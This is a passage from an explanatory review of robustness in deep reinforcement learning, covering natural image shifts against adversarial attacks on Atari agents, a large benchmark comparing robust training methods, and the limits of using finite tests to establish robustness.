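Adversarial training on images usually limits how much each pixel may change. Ordinary changes, such as a slight tilt of the camera, exceed that limit. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari-playing agents under such changes: brightness and contrast, blur, rotation, a shift of one or two pixels, compression artefacts and a change of perspective. All of these can be made without knowledge of the agent.

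Korkmaz first compared changes to the game's picture, such as a change of perspective, with a computed attack in five games. The change of perspective moved the corners of the picture by one to three pixels and lowered the agent's score about as much as the attack, or more, in every game. In JamesBond, the attack removed 45 per cent of the score and the change of perspective removed 87 per cent. The changes of perspective were also smaller than the attacks on a measure designed to match human judgements of how similar two images look. However, this attack looks for the smallest change that alters the agent's choice of action, so an attack designed to do the most damage might have lowered the scores further.

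Korkmaz then compared ordinary agents with agents trained by leading adversarial methods and found that the adversarially trained agents were more vulnerable to several of the natural changes. The finding covers several types of change in Atari games, so it does not establish that adversarial training weakens agents against natural shifts in general.

The training may not have helped because its pixel changes were so small. When Lechner and colleagues trained the gesture-reading robot, their attacks changed each colour value by at most 2 steps out of 256. Moving the edge between a black shape and a white background by one pixel changes some values by 255. An agent that has learned to ignore tiny differences in colour has had no practice with such a large change. This doesn't explain why the training did harm. Perhaps the agents came to depend more on the exact position of large, high-contrast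 shapes, which a shift or rotation alters.

### Many methods on many shifts

These studies each tested a few methods on a few shifts. Gu and colleagues evaluated four robust algorithms on *Robust Gymnasium*, which covers a wider range of shifts. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of 14 robust and 6 standard methods in 220 altered settings. The tasks included walking, moving objects, navigation and driving. The team trained each method five times and froze the policies before testing them.

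Scores for all the tasks are on a common scale, where 0 is usually the score of a random policy and 100 that of a strong reference policy. Robust methods led by an average of 10.3 points under the mildest shifts and 5.1 under the strongest. The larger lead near the clean environment suggests that some of these methods simply produced better policies. If they mainly protected against shifts, their lead would be expected to grow as the shifts became stronger, at least until every agent failed.

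Much of the robust methods' lead also comes from the learning algorithms they build on. To isolate this effect, Chen and colleagues compare each method with its own base algorithm where they can. The table gives both comparisons in points, with 95 per cent intervals for the gain over the base algorithm. "Offline" methods learn from a fixed set of recorded data, and "online" methods train in the simulator.

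| Type of method | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the average standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning rule or the observations | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
| Online, perturbs the simulated world | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline, alters the recorded data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Offline, generates possible futures | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

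Methods that generate possible futures add only 2.5 points to their base algorithm. Their apparent gain is larger, at 9.8 points, because all three use a strong base algorithm. The online methods have clearer gains. The 6.6-point gain from perturbing the simulated world is the most relevant figure here, because this group includes domain randomisation and adversarial forces, but only two methods in the group had a matching base algorithm.

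The other online figure, a gain of 5.5 points, could partly come from longer training. Two of the three methods behind it, ATLA and ATLA-SA, train against an adversary that alters the agent's observations. They trained for about 5 million steps, while ordinary PPO trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments had it too.

In separate tests on Hopper, Chen and colleagues grouped shifts by where they occur in the agent-environment loop. The table lists the highest-scoring online method for each group.

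| Shift in the test | Best online method | Perturbation in its training |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, such as weaker motors or pushes | Domain randomisation with SAC | Gravity, body and motor strength, each varied by up to 10% |
| Delayed actions | Domain randomisation with SAC | The same |
| Observations | ATLA-SA | Adversarial changes to observations |
| Actions | ATLA-SA | The same |

Each method scored highest on the kind of shift it had trained for and on one absent from its training. These results suggest transfer to a new kind of shift, but comparing final scores does not isolate the effect of the perturbation. ATLA-SA also has a memory of the last 100 steps, which ordinary PPO lacks, and SAC may cope better with delays than PPO even without randomisation. All the tests in this set used the same robot, and the highest-scoring offline methods varied between shifts.

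### What makes protection carry over

A perturbation can prepare an agent for a new shift if both require the same behaviour. In the cliff example, an agent trained on slippery ground takes the safe route, which also protects it from gusts of wind because they make the edge dangerous in the same way. But suppose mud on the safe route doubles the penalty for each step there. The safe route then returns 10 − 16 = −6, while the short route still returns 6 on dry ground. The agent trained on slippery ground therefore scores 12 less than the clean-trained one.

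Packer and colleagues saw a similar change of behaviour in HalfCheetah. Agents trained in the random and extreme versions leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps than those trained in the default version. They could recover after falling on their faces and keep their balance after violent leaps. This gait would probably help against many disturbances that make a robot stumble, but it was slower, which is a disadvantage when nothing disturbs the robot. The language-model agents that learned to keep trying after a failure likewise coped better with runtime errors they had not met in training.

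Variety in training helps by making narrow solutions fail. Leaning north is enough against one adversary but not against several that push in different directions. Similarly, agents trained at a single attack strength did poorly at other strengths. But the benefit of variety has a limit. On Hopper, Vinitsky and colleagues found that performance in the uneven tests rose up to three adversaries and then generally declined. They kept total practice fixed, so each additional adversary left less practice for the others. This may have weakened the adversaries and caused the decline, but the experiment does not confirm it.

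It also matters whether the agent can tell that something has changed. The agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments had no memory, so they could not identify the adversary and adapt to it. A robot with memory could notice that its steps keep falling short. If it has practised only on firm and slippery floors, it may mistake a motor delay for a slippery floor and slow down, which would work if slowing down also makes delays less harmful. Memory helps only if the agent has already learned a response that suits the new condition.

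An agent also has to learn to use its memory within the training budget. RL² relies entirely on memory, and when trained with A2C it succeeded in about 46 per cent of default episodes. Ordinary A2C with a similar memory network, but without RL²'s two-episode trials, succeeded in 81 per cent. Having a memory was therefore not enough to make an agent adaptable, even in a method designed for adaptation.

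### Why passing tests does not establish general robustness

Any finite set of tests leaves some situations untested. Two policies that choose the same actions in every tested situation would get identical scores, but they could act differently under a new shift, and one could succeed where the other fails. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes a related distinction between states that the agent's own policy visits, states that it could reach but normally does not, and states that it cannot reach. An experimenter can widen the test by placing the agent in some of the states it doesn't normally visit, but a realistic task has too many to try them all.

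Test results can be extended statistically to untested shifts only with an assumption about which shifts will occur. If an agent passed 220 independent tests drawn at random from the conditions of its deployment, an experimenter could be 95 per cent confident that it would fail in fewer than about 1.4 per cent of those conditions. But experimenters choose test conditions that are easy to simulate or already known to matter. In Chen and colleagues' main comparison, 26 of the 34 pairings of a task with a type of change involved gravity, the robot's body or the strength of its motors. A good score on those pairings is some evidence of how an agent would handle another change to the body, but very little evidence of how it would handle a broken camera.

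Testing is harder when disturbances can be combined. Ten disturbances that can each be present or absent produce 1,024 combinations, even if their strength is fixed. Chen and colleagues tested their strongest online and offline methods on combined shifts in a hopping task and a pushing task. The combined shifts lowered scores more than any of the individual shifts did, and both methods fell below half of their clean scores. An agent that passes a separate test for each disturbance may therefore still fail when several occur together.

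The size of a shift also does not reliably predict how much it harms performance. Chen and colleagues also tested a robot controller that uses camera images to insert a battery into a computer mouse. At the strongest level of blur, the controller kept 33 per cent of its clean performance. A change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much but had almost no effect on performance.

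A test can also miss a failure if it measures only whether the agent completes the task. In another of Chen and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm had to open a drawer under conditions outside its training ranges. Agents trained with domain randomisation succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time, but they exceeded the joint strain limit in every episode. A method that also penalised unsafe movements had the same success rate and stayed within the limit in 84 per cent of episodes.

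Experimenters can still test a narrower claim, that perturbed training protects agents against similar shifts they haven't seen. They would train an agent on every kind of perturbation but one, compare it with a clean-trained agent on the missing kind, and repeat with a different kind left out. If the perturbed-trained agents consistently lost less performance, that would be evidence for the claim. The evidence would be weaker for a shift that requires behaviour that wasn't rewarded under any of the training perturbations.
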